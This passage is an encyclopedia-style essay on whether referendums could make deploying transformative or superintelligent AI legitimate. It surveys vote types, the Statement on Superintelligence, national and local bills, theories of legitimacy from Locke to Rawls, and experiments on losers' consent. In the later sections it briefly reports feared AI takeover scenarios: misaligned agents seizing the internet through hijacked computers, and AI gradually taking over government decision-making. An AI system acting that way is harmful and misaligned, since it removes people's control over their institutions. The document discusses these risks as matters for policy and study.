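# Popular votes as a source of legitimacy for deploying transformative AI

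## Kinds of popular vote and what they could decide about AI

In a popular vote, the electorate of a city, state or country answers a policy question itself instead of leaving it to its representatives. Voters have decided on constitutions, treaties, taxes and power stations this way. Some politicians, campaigners and writers now argue that the public should also have a say before anyone builds or releases the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals rest on the idea that public approval could make the use of such systems legitimate, or that public refusal could make a prohibition legitimate, because people would have good reason to accept an outcome the electorate chose. How far a vote can do this depends partly on the kind of vote, since a ballot staged by a ruler is very different from one that citizens force by collecting signatures.

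### Types of vote

The general term for these votes is "referendum", which ConstitutionNet's *Referendum*, an entry in an online glossary on constitution-building, defines as a vote by the population on whether to adopt a measure submitted by officials. In a government-called referendum, the government or parliament chooses to hold the vote and decides what to ask. In 2011, the British Parliament asked voters whether to replace the country's system for electing members of parliament with the "alternative vote", under which voters rank the candidates. About 68% voted no. Parliament had decided in advance that a yes vote would oblige ministers to bring the new system into force.

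An advisory vote leaves the authorities legally free to act against the result. The referendum that the British government called in 2016 on leaving the European Union was advisory, because the Act behind it attached no legal consequence to either answer. After 52% voted to leave, the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed a further Act of Parliament before they could begin the withdrawal. The result proved very hard to ignore despite having no legal force, and Parliament passed that Act within two months of the ruling.

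Citizens can sometimes force a vote against the government's wishes through a citizens' initiative. In Switzerland, organisers who collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months can put their own wording of a constitutional amendment to a national vote. In February 2022, the Swiss voted on an initiative to ban experiments on animals and people, and about 79% rejected it.

Other votes are required by a constitution. Ireland cannot amend its constitution without a referendum, and it held one in 2018 before lifting its near-total ban on abortion. The Pacific state of Palau once required a referendum on a technology. Its 1981 constitution prohibited nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants and nuclear waste on its territory unless three quarters of those voting approved in a referendum on that specific question.

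A plebiscite, in the narrow sense, is a vote that a ruler holds to confirm a choice already made. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized power in France on 2 December 1851 and asked the electorate to endorse him later that month. The official count gave him more than seven million votes to roughly 640,000, but it is not clear that a no vote would have removed him. The word is also used more loosely. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, applies it to Chile's 2022 vote on a draft constitution, which voters were free to reject and did. The narrow sense is more useful for AI, because it is close to what would happen in a referendum on a system that hundreds of millions of people already use at work. By then, a no vote might be impractical to carry out.

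An opinion poll differs from a popular vote in that pollsters question only a sample, no campaign is needed beforehand, and no official has to act on the result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey, published days before the November 2026 US elections, in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The result had no legal effect. Citizens' assemblies, in which members chosen by lot study a question, also consult the public without a mass vote.

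### Transformative AI, superintelligence, development and deployment

Transformative AI is AI that would change economies and societies about as much as industrialisation did, or more. The term describes effects, whereas superintelligence describes ability and means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. A system can be one without being the other. A system no cleverer than a competent office worker could be transformative if it were cheap enough to run millions of copies, while a superintelligence confined to a laboratory might for a time change nothing outside it. Testers can try to measure ability before release, but effects on society appear only once a system is in use, so any vote on "transformative" AI would partly be a vote on a forecast of those effects.

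Campaigners and legislators define superintelligence differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, concerns systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" tasks instead of essentially all. Sanders and Casar use a far lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill in the US Congress. Their definition covers any system that can match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the first criterion, a prohibition could arguably reach models that companies already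 sell.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, had warned of this kind of overreach in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted in November 2025. Ball described a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research and reasons about law better than any person. He expected something like it by about 2030 and thought it could well be harmless, but feared that a statute against superintelligence would ban it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that a law could name the harms society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and make companies show independent experts that their systems will not cause them. Such a law would not need to define superintelligence. This approach may work for a regulator with a technical staff, but it is harder to see how it would work on a ballot paper, where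 voters need to know roughly which systems they are permitting or forbidding.

Development means building a system, including its training and the developer's own tests. Deployment means putting it into use outside that testing, such as by opening a chatbot to the public or selling a model to a bank. A company that uses a new model in its own business has also deployed it, even if no outsider can use it, so deployment can begin well before the public hears of a launch.

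Proposals for a ban differ on whether they cover development, deployment or both. The Statement is about development. In November 2026 the council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously to prohibit distribution and deployment within the city, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British bill would prohibit development, deployment and operation. A ban on deployment alone leaves a company free to build and keep the system, with whatever risk of theft or loss of control that brings. Ball objected to a ban on development in the debate, arguing that nobody can find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it.

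### Decisions a vote could concern

The narrowest question a popular vote could decide would be whether a particular AI system may be released. Ball imagined a law under which the US Supreme Court would vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He did not support the idea, but he expected the court to clear the models unanimously and said that the outcome would not worry him. He was more afraid of a panel with a vaguer mandate, which might block a beneficial model because it would displace jobs. Putting the same decision to voters would add a practical difficulty, because developers release new models far more often than any country could hold national votes.

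Voters could instead adopt a standing rule and leave officials to apply it to each system, as some Californian initiatives proposed. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* describes a measure that would require chatbot providers to tell users under 18 that they are talking to an AI, and to maintain a protocol against encouraging suicide or self-harm. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a more ambitious measure, which would have created a state commission and required AI companies to submit plans for its approval, showing how they would honour their commitments to serve humanity or the public interest. Voters would have left the commission to judge the companies, but the measure did not reach the November 2026 ballot.

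A moratorium is a prohibition that lasts for a limited time or until a condition is met. *S. 4214*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders and Casar's later bill would similarly pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Both pauses would last until their conditions are met, so a hostile or deadlocked legislature could prolong them indefinitely.

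Sanders and Casar propose a ban on superintelligence itself, with no stated end. Such a ban is "permanent" only in the sense that it continues unless someone acts to remove it, since a later legislature can repeal a statute and a later electorate can reverse a vote.

The remaining possibility is a vote on the conditions for lifting a ban. Voters might set those conditions at the start, or their approval might be one of the conditions, with the vote held once developers claim to have met the others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out half of the text, which is about what the public wants.

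### The Statement on Superintelligence and "strong public buy-in"

The institute released the Statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the weeks after the launch, reported almost 65,000 signatures. A later count on the institute's site for the Statement was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

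Both conditions must hold before the prohibition ends, so the public could keep the ban in place but could not lift it alone. Even if a large majority voted for superintelligence, the ban would remain while scientists still disagreed about its safety.

The Statement's site, press release and newsletter do not define public buy-in. They do not specify whose support counts, how large a share makes it strong, or whether a poll, a parliament or a referendum should measure it. Tegmark gave no measure in the debate either, and said that the vagueness of the text was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that people agreed child pornography should be illegal before lawyers had settled how to define a child or pornography, and that this agreement created the political will to work out the details. He hoped the Statement would do the same.

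Other signatories read the Statement similarly. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi described it as a way to create common knowledge that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, not as a request for a particular policy. That is a fair defence of an open letter, but it means nobody can cite the Statement as a demand for a referendum, since favourable polls or a vote in Congress would satisfy its wording equally well.

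In practice the institute has used polls. Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cited a national US survey that the institute published alongside the Statement. In it, 73% supported robust regulation, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Tegmark has used the last figure to say that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That 95% is evidently everyone outside the 5%, so it would include people who would welcome superintelligence under regulation and, presumably, people with no opinion. The 64% endorsed the Statement's scientific condition, but it is unknown how many of them would support developing superintelligence once scientists had reached a consensus, which a test of buy-in would have to measure. Anthony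 Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI companies had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable and that "we did", but the survey he was presenting covered only the US.

"Buy-in" can also mean support that a well-funded developer can try to produce through advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, recalled hearing at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that the company needed "to sell the public" on human-level AI or people would not let it be built. Support measured by polls could appear one month and be gone the next. A formal vote would not remove the advertising, but it would at least have a fixed date, a fixed question and an official count.

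### Who could call a vote

Legislators have taken up the idea of a prohibition since the Statement appeared, but so far they have not put it to a popular vote. In September 2026, more than 70 British members of parliament and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of the bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced that month. The government opposes the bill. Britain has no citizens' initiative at national level, so a referendum would need an Act of Parliament, and supporters of the ban would have to get it past the same government. In Bloomington, the mayor vetoed the council's ordinance on 19 November for reasons of enforcement, legal authority, privacy and the local innovation economy (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). An override required six council votes.

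In a few countries, citizens could start a vote on AI without waiting for the government. Switzerland is the clearest case, because voters there can use an initiative to add almost any rule to the federal constitution. Italians can force a vote on repealing an existing law by collecting 500,000 signatures, but that would do little to stop a technology that no law yet authorises. New Zealanders can petition for a national referendum on any subject, but the result is only advisory.

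The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has no procedure for a national referendum, but many of its states allow initiatives. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, from April 2026, maps which states let citizens propose both ordinary laws and constitutional amendments, which permit only one of these, and which have no initiative at all. California, home to OpenAI and many of its competitors, allows initiatives, and organisers there have tried several times to use them on AI. Besides the chatbot and public-benefit proposals, organisers were cleared to gather signatures for a measure on AI use by minors, described in Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors*. Clearance is an early stage, and a proposal can still be dropped after it. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety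 Commission Initiative (2026)* describes one that was filed on 1 December 2025, cleared on 5 February and withdrawn three weeks later.

Child safety suits these campaigns for legal as well as political reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, noted that a presidential executive order against state AI laws proposed leaving lawful child safety rules to the states. A state initiative that decided whether a company could release a frontier model would be much more open to federal challenge.

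Towns and cities can also hold votes, even on matters they have no power to decide. At a meeting in Bloomington, Illinois, residents chose to put a question on the ballot calling on the federal government to ban certain weapons transfers (WGLT, 2026). A town could ask its voters about superintelligence in the same way and send the result to Washington. The 2026 local votes on data centres had more direct force because local governments control land use.

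No body can call a vote of the world's population. The United Nations General Assembly gives each government one vote regardless of its population, and there is no global electoral roll. When Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders said that Americans and "people throughout the world" must determine the future of humanity, but no procedure exists for the second group to do so. The nearest substitute would be a series of national referendums, and governments that never hold free votes at home would have to agree to it.

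No country appears to have voted on deploying AI. The closest precedents are national votes on other technologies, such as nuclear power. In early 2026, the South African columnist Steven Boykey Sidley complained in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* that a handful of companies had brought AI into billions of people's lives without a referendum anywhere, and he called for a vote. He acknowledged the usual objections, including competition with China and poorly informed voters, and admitted he had "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

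## What makes a decision legitimate and what a vote adds

Calls for a referendum on AI, like the Statement's demand for public buy-in, assume that public approval makes a decision legitimate. Legitimacy has two meanings, and a vote could provide either kind without the other. Normative legitimacy is the right of a body or procedure to decide for others, and whether anyone has that right is a moral question. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was made in the right way and that they should accept it, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments.

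### Legitimacy, correctness and lawfulness

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes perceived legitimacy from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. A perfectly benevolent AI could still provoke a political crisis if the people living under it did not accept its makers' right to set the rules. Abiri's main evidence is social media, which gave far more people a chance to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should control what others see. Meta responded by setting up a court-like Oversight Board that issues reasoned rulings on content. Abiri grants that such a body can make individual rulings less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should hold that power in the first place.

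Legitimacy is also distinct from being right and from being lawful. In October 1955, Sweden held an advisory referendum on whether to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, and about 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. The vote was fair, but the policy they chose was probably bad, because Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left. Parliament decided on the change anyway in 1963, and traffic switched sides four years later. Parliament acted lawfully and, by most later judgements, correctly. A Swede who had voted with the majority could still have asked what gave parliament the right to overrule voters after choosing to consult them.

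Even a lawful vote can lack normative legitimacy. In 1959, Swiss men rejected national voting rights for women by about two to one. The constitution gave them the power to do so, and the result stood until 1971, but it is hard to see what right they had to decide for women, who could not take part.

### Four accounts of the right to decide

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. He thought that people who agree to form a community also agree to accept the decisions of its majority, because a community that required unanimity could hardly act. He also thought that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws. On this view, a majority vote on AI would bind the people who voted against it, since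 they had already accepted majority rule.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts Locke's premise but denies that this follows from it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argued that consent must be a deliberate and voluntary act, and that very few citizens have ever consented in this way. Staying in one's native country does not count, because leaving is difficult and most people never think of staying as a choice. Simmons has also denied that voting is a form of consent. He imagined condemned prisoners allowed to vote between a firing squad and a lethal injection. Even a unanimous vote for the firing squad would not show that they consented to being shot.

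A ballot that offered only two ways of deploying a system would have the same defect for anyone who wanted neither. If the ballot included a real option to refuse, people who voted for deployment would come closer to consenting, but those who voted against it would have explicitly withheld their consent. A bare majority therefore fails the consent test as Simmons understands it. A developer would need the agreement of everyone exposed to the system, or some way for objectors to stay out of its reach. Objectors can avoid some uses of AI, as when a patient asks a doctor not to use an AI note-taker, but they can't opt out of a transformed labour market. Hardly any law meets this standard either, and Simmons concluded that most citizens have no general duty to obey the state. Readers who reject that conclusion can still take his argument as a reason not to describe a referendum result as everyone's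 consent.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about what justice requires, and that each person's judgement tends to favour the interests and experiences they know best. Nobody can therefore expect society to run on their judgement alone. Giving everyone an equal say lets people see that the community treats them as equals, even when they lose the vote. This account is the most favourable to referendums, because a majority vote counts each ballot equally and favours neither answer in advance.

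But Christiano attaches two conditions. Equality must extend to the stages before the vote, so the result would be weaker if a company could buy most of the advertising or a government could choose a slanted question. A majority also exceeds its authority if it takes away the equal standing that its authority rests on, for example by disenfranchising a minority or suppressing its basic liberties. A vote to deploy superintelligence could end that equal standing if the system gave its owner enough power to ignore later elections.

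David Estlund objects that fairness alone is not enough to make a decision legitimate. A coin toss also treats everyone equally, yet few people would want to settle a war or a tax that way. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that a procedure has authority only if it tends to reach better decisions than chance, and does so in a way that people with any reasonable point of view can accept. His model is the criminal jury. A jury's verdict binds the court even if it convicts an innocent person, because the procedure as a whole is reasonably reliable and no private person has a better claim to replace it. Estlund uses the same reasoning against rule by experts. Somebody may know more than the public, but other people can reasonably dispute who that person is, and superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

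Under Estlund's standard, the legitimacy of an AI referendum depends on whether the electorate is likely to judge this kind of question well, and whether another acceptable procedure, such as a vote in parliament, would do noticeably better. A bare majority does not establish either. The jury theorem is a mathematical result showing that large groups can be very reliable if each voter is slightly more often right than wrong. Its assumptions may not hold for a technology that few people understand, and Estlund himself put little weight on it. On his account, a decision about AI by a fair and well-informed electorate can be legitimate even if it is mistaken.

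John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens may use the state's power on fundamental matters only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. He also argued that citizens voting on such matters should be ready to justify their choice by reasons that people of other religions and philosophies could accept. A ban on superintelligence would meet this second requirement if voters supported it because superintelligence might kill people or destroy democratic government, but not if the same share of voters supported it because they believed thinking machines offend God.

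A count of ballots cannot distinguish those two cases, so a bare majority is not enough for Rawls. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check voters' reasons, although campaigners' arguments are some guide to them. Rawls accepted that citizens who share reasons may still disagree and have to vote. Reasonable citizens can weigh the risks of a powerful system against its medical benefits and reach opposite answers. The majority's decision would be legitimate as long as people had voted for the right kind of reasons.

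### The dispute over a popular will

None of these accounts requires the electorate to have a single will, but politicians often treat a referendum result as the will of the people. The American political scientist William Riker argued against this idea in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He held that the outcome of a vote depends on the counting method as well as on what the voters want, so nobody can identify one outcome as the people's choice.

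The same preferences can produce different winners under different voting rules. Suppose 100 voters are choosing between unrestricted release of a powerful model, release under licence and a ban. Forty rank them in that order, 35 prefer a ban, then licensing, then unrestricted release, and 25 prefer licensing, then a ban, then unrestricted release. If everyone has one vote and the option with the most votes wins, unrestricted release wins with 40. If the top two options go to a run-off, the supporters of licensing switch to the ban, which wins by 60 to 40. If each pair of options is put to a separate vote, licensing wins, beating unrestricted release by 60 to 40 and the ban by 65 to 35.

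Riker also relied on voting cycles, in which every option loses to some other option, and on politicians' ability to manipulate the agenda. He concluded that elections can at most let voters remove officials they dislike. A referendum removes nobody from office, so on his view it would have little value.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical episodes that Riker had presented as cycles or manipulation and argued that Riker had misread nearly all of them. He also argued that sensible counting methods usually agree when applied to real electorates' preferences. The example above partly supports him. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second gives licensing 125 points, the ban 95 and unrestricted release 80, so this method picks the same winner as the separate contests. The odd results come from methods that ignore voters' second choices at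 the start. Those results are a good reason to choose the method carefully, but they do not show that the voters had no discernible preference.

Albert Weale's objection in *The Will of the People* (2018) applies more directly to referendums, and Mackie's reply does less to answer it. A majority is only part of the people, and a yes-or-no question can put voters with incompatible aims on the same side. In Britain's 2016 referendum, some Leave voters wanted close trading ties with the European Union and others wanted a clean break, so the result could not show that a majority supported any particular form of departure. A vote to "allow" superintelligence would have the same weakness, because people who voted yes might disagree completely about who should own the superintelligence and under what rules.

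Francis Cheneval and Alice el-Wakil defend referendums without relying on the idea of a popular will. In *The Institutional Design of Referendums* (2018), they treat popular votes as one institution among several in a representative system, and argue that the value of these votes depends on their design. They favour binding votes that citizens initiate, and distrust those that a government calls at its own convenience. On this view, a referendum checks representatives and settles a disputed question for the time being. This seems a more defensible case for a vote on AI than an appeal to the popular will. Weale's objection still rules out reading detailed instructions into the result, but a fair procedure can give a majority the right to decide even if it does not speak for everyone.

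### Who wants a referendum

A government that won a vote on AI would still need the losing side to accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. People who think the vote was a sham may break the rules, move their work abroad or immediately campaign to reverse the decision.

Surveys in established democracies find strong public support for referendums, but this may not mean that people would respect the result of one, because their support seems to depend partly on whether they expect to win. *If I'll win it, I want it* (Werner, 2019) reports a Dutch survey of 1,289 people in which support varied considerably with the proposal. People were keener on a referendum when they favoured the proposal and believed that most others agreed with them. *Cue-taking, populist attitudes, and support for holding a referendum* reports a similar pattern from experiments in Austria and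 Germany, where support depended mainly on people's attitudes to the policy and their preferred party's position, and much less on the views of experts or the general public. Demand for a vote on AI may therefore come largely from people who expect to win it, who would be the opponents of superintelligence in the United States, based on current polls.

### Acceptance in Indonesian villages

The best evidence that a vote can itself create approval comes from rural Indonesia. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied 49 villages applying for money to build roads, irrigation systems and other projects. Olken randomly assigned 17 of them to choose their proposals by popular vote. The other 32 chose at meetings of village representatives, the programme's usual method. Both groups listed candidate projects in the same way. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while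 an average of 807 villagers, or 79% of those eligible, voted.

Each village selected one project for the whole community and another that only women could choose. Voting did not change the type of community-wide project that villages selected, but it did change how people felt about the choice. Across both kinds of project, the share of villagers who thought the choice matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher where a vote was held. Overall satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher, and villagers were 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food.

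Participation seems to explain much of this. Satisfaction with the general project rose among both men and women, but satisfaction with the women's project rose clearly only among women, the only people who could vote on it. Most of the effect also remained after Olken controlled for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. Villagers' opinions of the village head and the Indonesian president did not change, so the votes had not simply made people feel better about government in general.

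However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because the alternative was a sparsely attended meeting that local elites could dominate, and nobody was voting to impose a serious risk on a neighbour. The effect on perceived fairness was about 12 percentage points in villages where household spending was near the bottom of the sample's range, and close to zero in those near the top. The effect may therefore be weaker still in rich democracies, where voters already regularly elect their representatives and have other ways to be heard.

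### Winning and losing in Swedish experiments

Researchers in Sweden compared the effect of the procedure with the effect of winning. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson published a field experiment in Swedish high schools in 2012, and *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, by Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, reported another with 215 students. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) combined classroom experiments of this kind with a larger set of survey experiments, 28 in all.

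In the classrooms, the researchers gave each class about $290 on average and asked whether it wanted to donate the money to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. The pupils stated their preferences and discussed the choice for about twenty minutes. The class then decided by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random, such as a direct vote or a decision by representatives or experts. Afterwards the pupils rated how fair the procedure had been and how willing they were to accept the outcome.

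Pupils rated direct votes as fairer than decisions by experts or representatives, by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their willingness to accept the decision barely differed between procedures (−0.04 to 0.07). Getting the outcome they wanted raised acceptance by 0.16 to 0.26. It also made them rate the procedure as fairer, so a high fairness rating after a referendum may partly reflect satisfaction with the result.

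Interference with a vote had a clearer effect. In one comparison, the experimenters favoured the option that had lost and made some classes vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes than in classes that voted without interference. A fair vote may therefore do more to avoid resentment than to create enthusiasm. A government that repeated an AI referendum until it got the result it wanted would probably reduce acceptance of the decision.

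The team also tested the pattern on a real controversy by asking 1,001 Swedish adults to imagine that either the local council or the voters in a referendum had decided whether to ban begging. Respondents considered the referendum somewhat fairer, but it raised acceptance of the decision by only 0.024, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A favourable decision raised acceptance by 0.416. These respondents reacted to a scenario, and most participants in the other experiments were teenagers, so the figures are only a rough guide to a national vote. Procedure might matter even less when the stakes are higher. Esaiasson and colleagues cite work by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, who found that procedures made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them.

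Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, draw on twelve experiments to argue that researchers should judge participatory procedures by comparing them with representative government. Critics instead point to the gap between winners and losers after a referendum, as if good citizens should accept a fair defeat as readily as a win, though decisions by representatives produce winners and losers too. The correction is sound, but the begging experiment already makes this comparison, and participants there considered the referendum fairer while being hardly more willing to accept its result.

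### Turnout, margin and losers' consent

The size of a victory matters too, especially to those who lost. In a study described by Arnesen (2019) in *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*, respondents in Norway said whether the government should follow the result of a referendum on joining the European Union, which the country has twice voted against. The turnout, the majority and the winning side varied, and the share who said the government should follow the result ranged from nearly everyone to only about a quarter. Losers were much less willing than winners to treat the result as a mandate, and needed a larger majority to do so. Arnesen concluded that holding an advisory referendum does not automatically make a decision more legitimate to the public.

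*Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found that turnout and margin also influenced acceptance in experiments across seven European countries. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* (Arnesen) describes experiments with 17,956 people in six countries, in which respondents needed more persuading to accept an unwanted change than an unwanted continuation of the status quo. A vote to release a new AI system might therefore meet more resistance from the losing side than a vote to keep it off the market, as long as people did not yet depend on it.

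Politicians and journalists can change how the public interprets turnout figures. Kirkland and Wood (2017) compared two British ballots and found that the public can come to see a vote with lower turnout as more legitimate than one with higher turnout, depending on how influential people describe it. For the same reason, people would probably still dispute a mandate for or against AI after the count.

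Losing a real referendum does not necessarily turn people against the political system. Marien and a co-author surveyed 1,049 people in a Belgian neighbourhood that held a contested local vote and in a similar one that did not, before and after the vote. Political support rose in the neighbourhood that voted because it rose among the winners, and it did not fall significantly among the losers. However, the study measured general trust in politics rather than willingness to obey a particular decision.

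### An attempt to improve losers' consent with AI

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI tools could make losing a vote easier to accept. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. Before the vote, an AI system had interviewed some of them aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw an interactive display that arranged other participants by their predicted support for the proposal and played recordings of their experiences.

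The display increased trust in the decisions by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Willingness to abide by them rose by roughly half as much, though that estimate was less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but did little to increase acceptance. It also reduced the display's effect on trust to about 0.2 of a standard deviation. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested in the process and took the loss harder. One participant who gave an interview but never saw the display said that a favourable result would mean "they must have listened", but that the feeling of being heard would disappear after a defeat.

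The decisions were simulated, and the researchers had selected the opinions shown to participants to match the losing result. Participants came to trust a procedure that had no authority to decide anything and whose outcome was fixed in advance. There were good reasons for this design in an experiment, but a government or AI company could use similar tools to build acceptance of a choice it had already made. Greater trust would then be evidence that the presentation worked, and the public would still have no say.

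### How much comes from winning

In the fifteen comparisons by Esaiasson and colleagues where a direct vote replaced a decision by experts or representatives, the vote raised acceptance by an average of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 0.34, nearly six times as much. The average is rough because some comparisons share participants, but the direction is very consistent. These estimates suggest a wider gap than Esaiasson and colleagues describe, since they put the effect of a favourable outcome at about twice that of the procedure.

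Olken's results are more favorable to voting. Holding a vote raised villagers' ratings of how well the project matched their wishes by about 0.06, compared with nearly 0.10 for having the project built in their own hamlet. A vote on AI in a rich democracy would be more like the Swedish cases, with strong opinions on both sides and a working parliament as the alternative. The losers would probably consider the vote fairer than a decision by ministers or companies, but most of their reluctance to accept the result would remain. Esaiasson and colleagues add that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over many decisions, even if they do little to increase acceptance of any single one. A country whose first national referendum was on superintelligence would have had no time to build that trust.

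## The argument that deploying transformative AI requires a popular vote

Making a decision easier to accept is a modest reason to hold a referendum. A more demanding argument is that nobody has the right to deploy transformative AI without one:

1. Deploying transformative AI would change everyone's life profoundly, and perhaps irreversibly.
2. Such a change needs authorisation from the people.
3. AI companies cannot give that authorisation.
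4. Ordinary elections and legislation have not given it and cannot.
5. A popular vote would give it.

If the argument works, deploying such a system without winning a vote would be illegitimate even if it were lawful and turned out well.

### Lazar and Pascal's case for a "democratic greenlight"

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal set out versions of the first three premises in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), which Harvard's Ash Center also published as *AGI and Democracy*. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They expected AGI to disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation, so it would count as transformative AI.

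They argued that a few people at a few companies are making a choice about AGI that will affect everyone, and called this "self-evidently undemocratic". They also complained that public debate had covered only guardrails, the rules that limit a technology's harms, and not whether people want AGI at all.

Lazar and Pascal wrote that the people in a democracy should govern together "at least through our representatives", and an act of Congress permitting or forbidding AGI would meet that standard. They also wrote that "We, the People, have to call the question", which in a meeting means ending the debate and voting, but they named no procedure and did not call for a referendum. Anyone who uses their essay to argue for a referendum has to show that representatives cannot authorise AGI and that voters can.

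### How large and how lasting the change would be

AI companies are badly placed to deny that the change would be profound. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. The warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because prospectuses list remote dangers to protect companies from lawsuits. But a company that gives investors this warning can hardly tell the public that deployment is a private matter.

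It is less obvious that the change would be irreversible, but Lazar and Pascal describe one way it could be. If AGI were better than officials at designing and enforcing rules, governments would have good reason to give it those tasks. They might then let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually let it set society's priorities. This could happen without anyone seizing power or the AI rebelling. Human supervisors would offer little protection, because research on automation suggests that people are bad at taking over from a machine at critical moments. The public might eventually lose the practical ability to reverse its decision. This scenario is speculative, but it clearly illustrates what an irreversible change would be.

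Some transformative technologies have needed approval from legislatures or voters. This complicates the common objection that steam power, electricity and the internet also transformed society without a referendum. Britain's early railway companies needed an Act of Parliament for each line, and Parliament rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters repeatedly refused to admit them before agreeing in 1925. Railways needed land and cars needed public roads, which gave authorities an obvious point at which to refuse permission. The lack of such a point for software may partly explain why AI has spread with so little formal permission.

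The absence of a vote in the past also doesn't show that none was owed, since most British adults in 1825 could not vote for Parliament either. A better reply is that AI may be deployed much faster than electricity, which took decades to spread and so gave legislators time to write safety rules as problems appeared. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI firms. The historical objection is strong if deployment turns out to be as gradual as electrification, but we can infer little from the comparison about what the public is owed if deployment is much faster.

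### Whether the people must authorise it

Even a profound change may not need public authorisation. Novels, religions and contraceptives have changed how people live, and liberal societies do not usually require a vote on them first. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, applies a similar doubt to AI, opposing the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about it.

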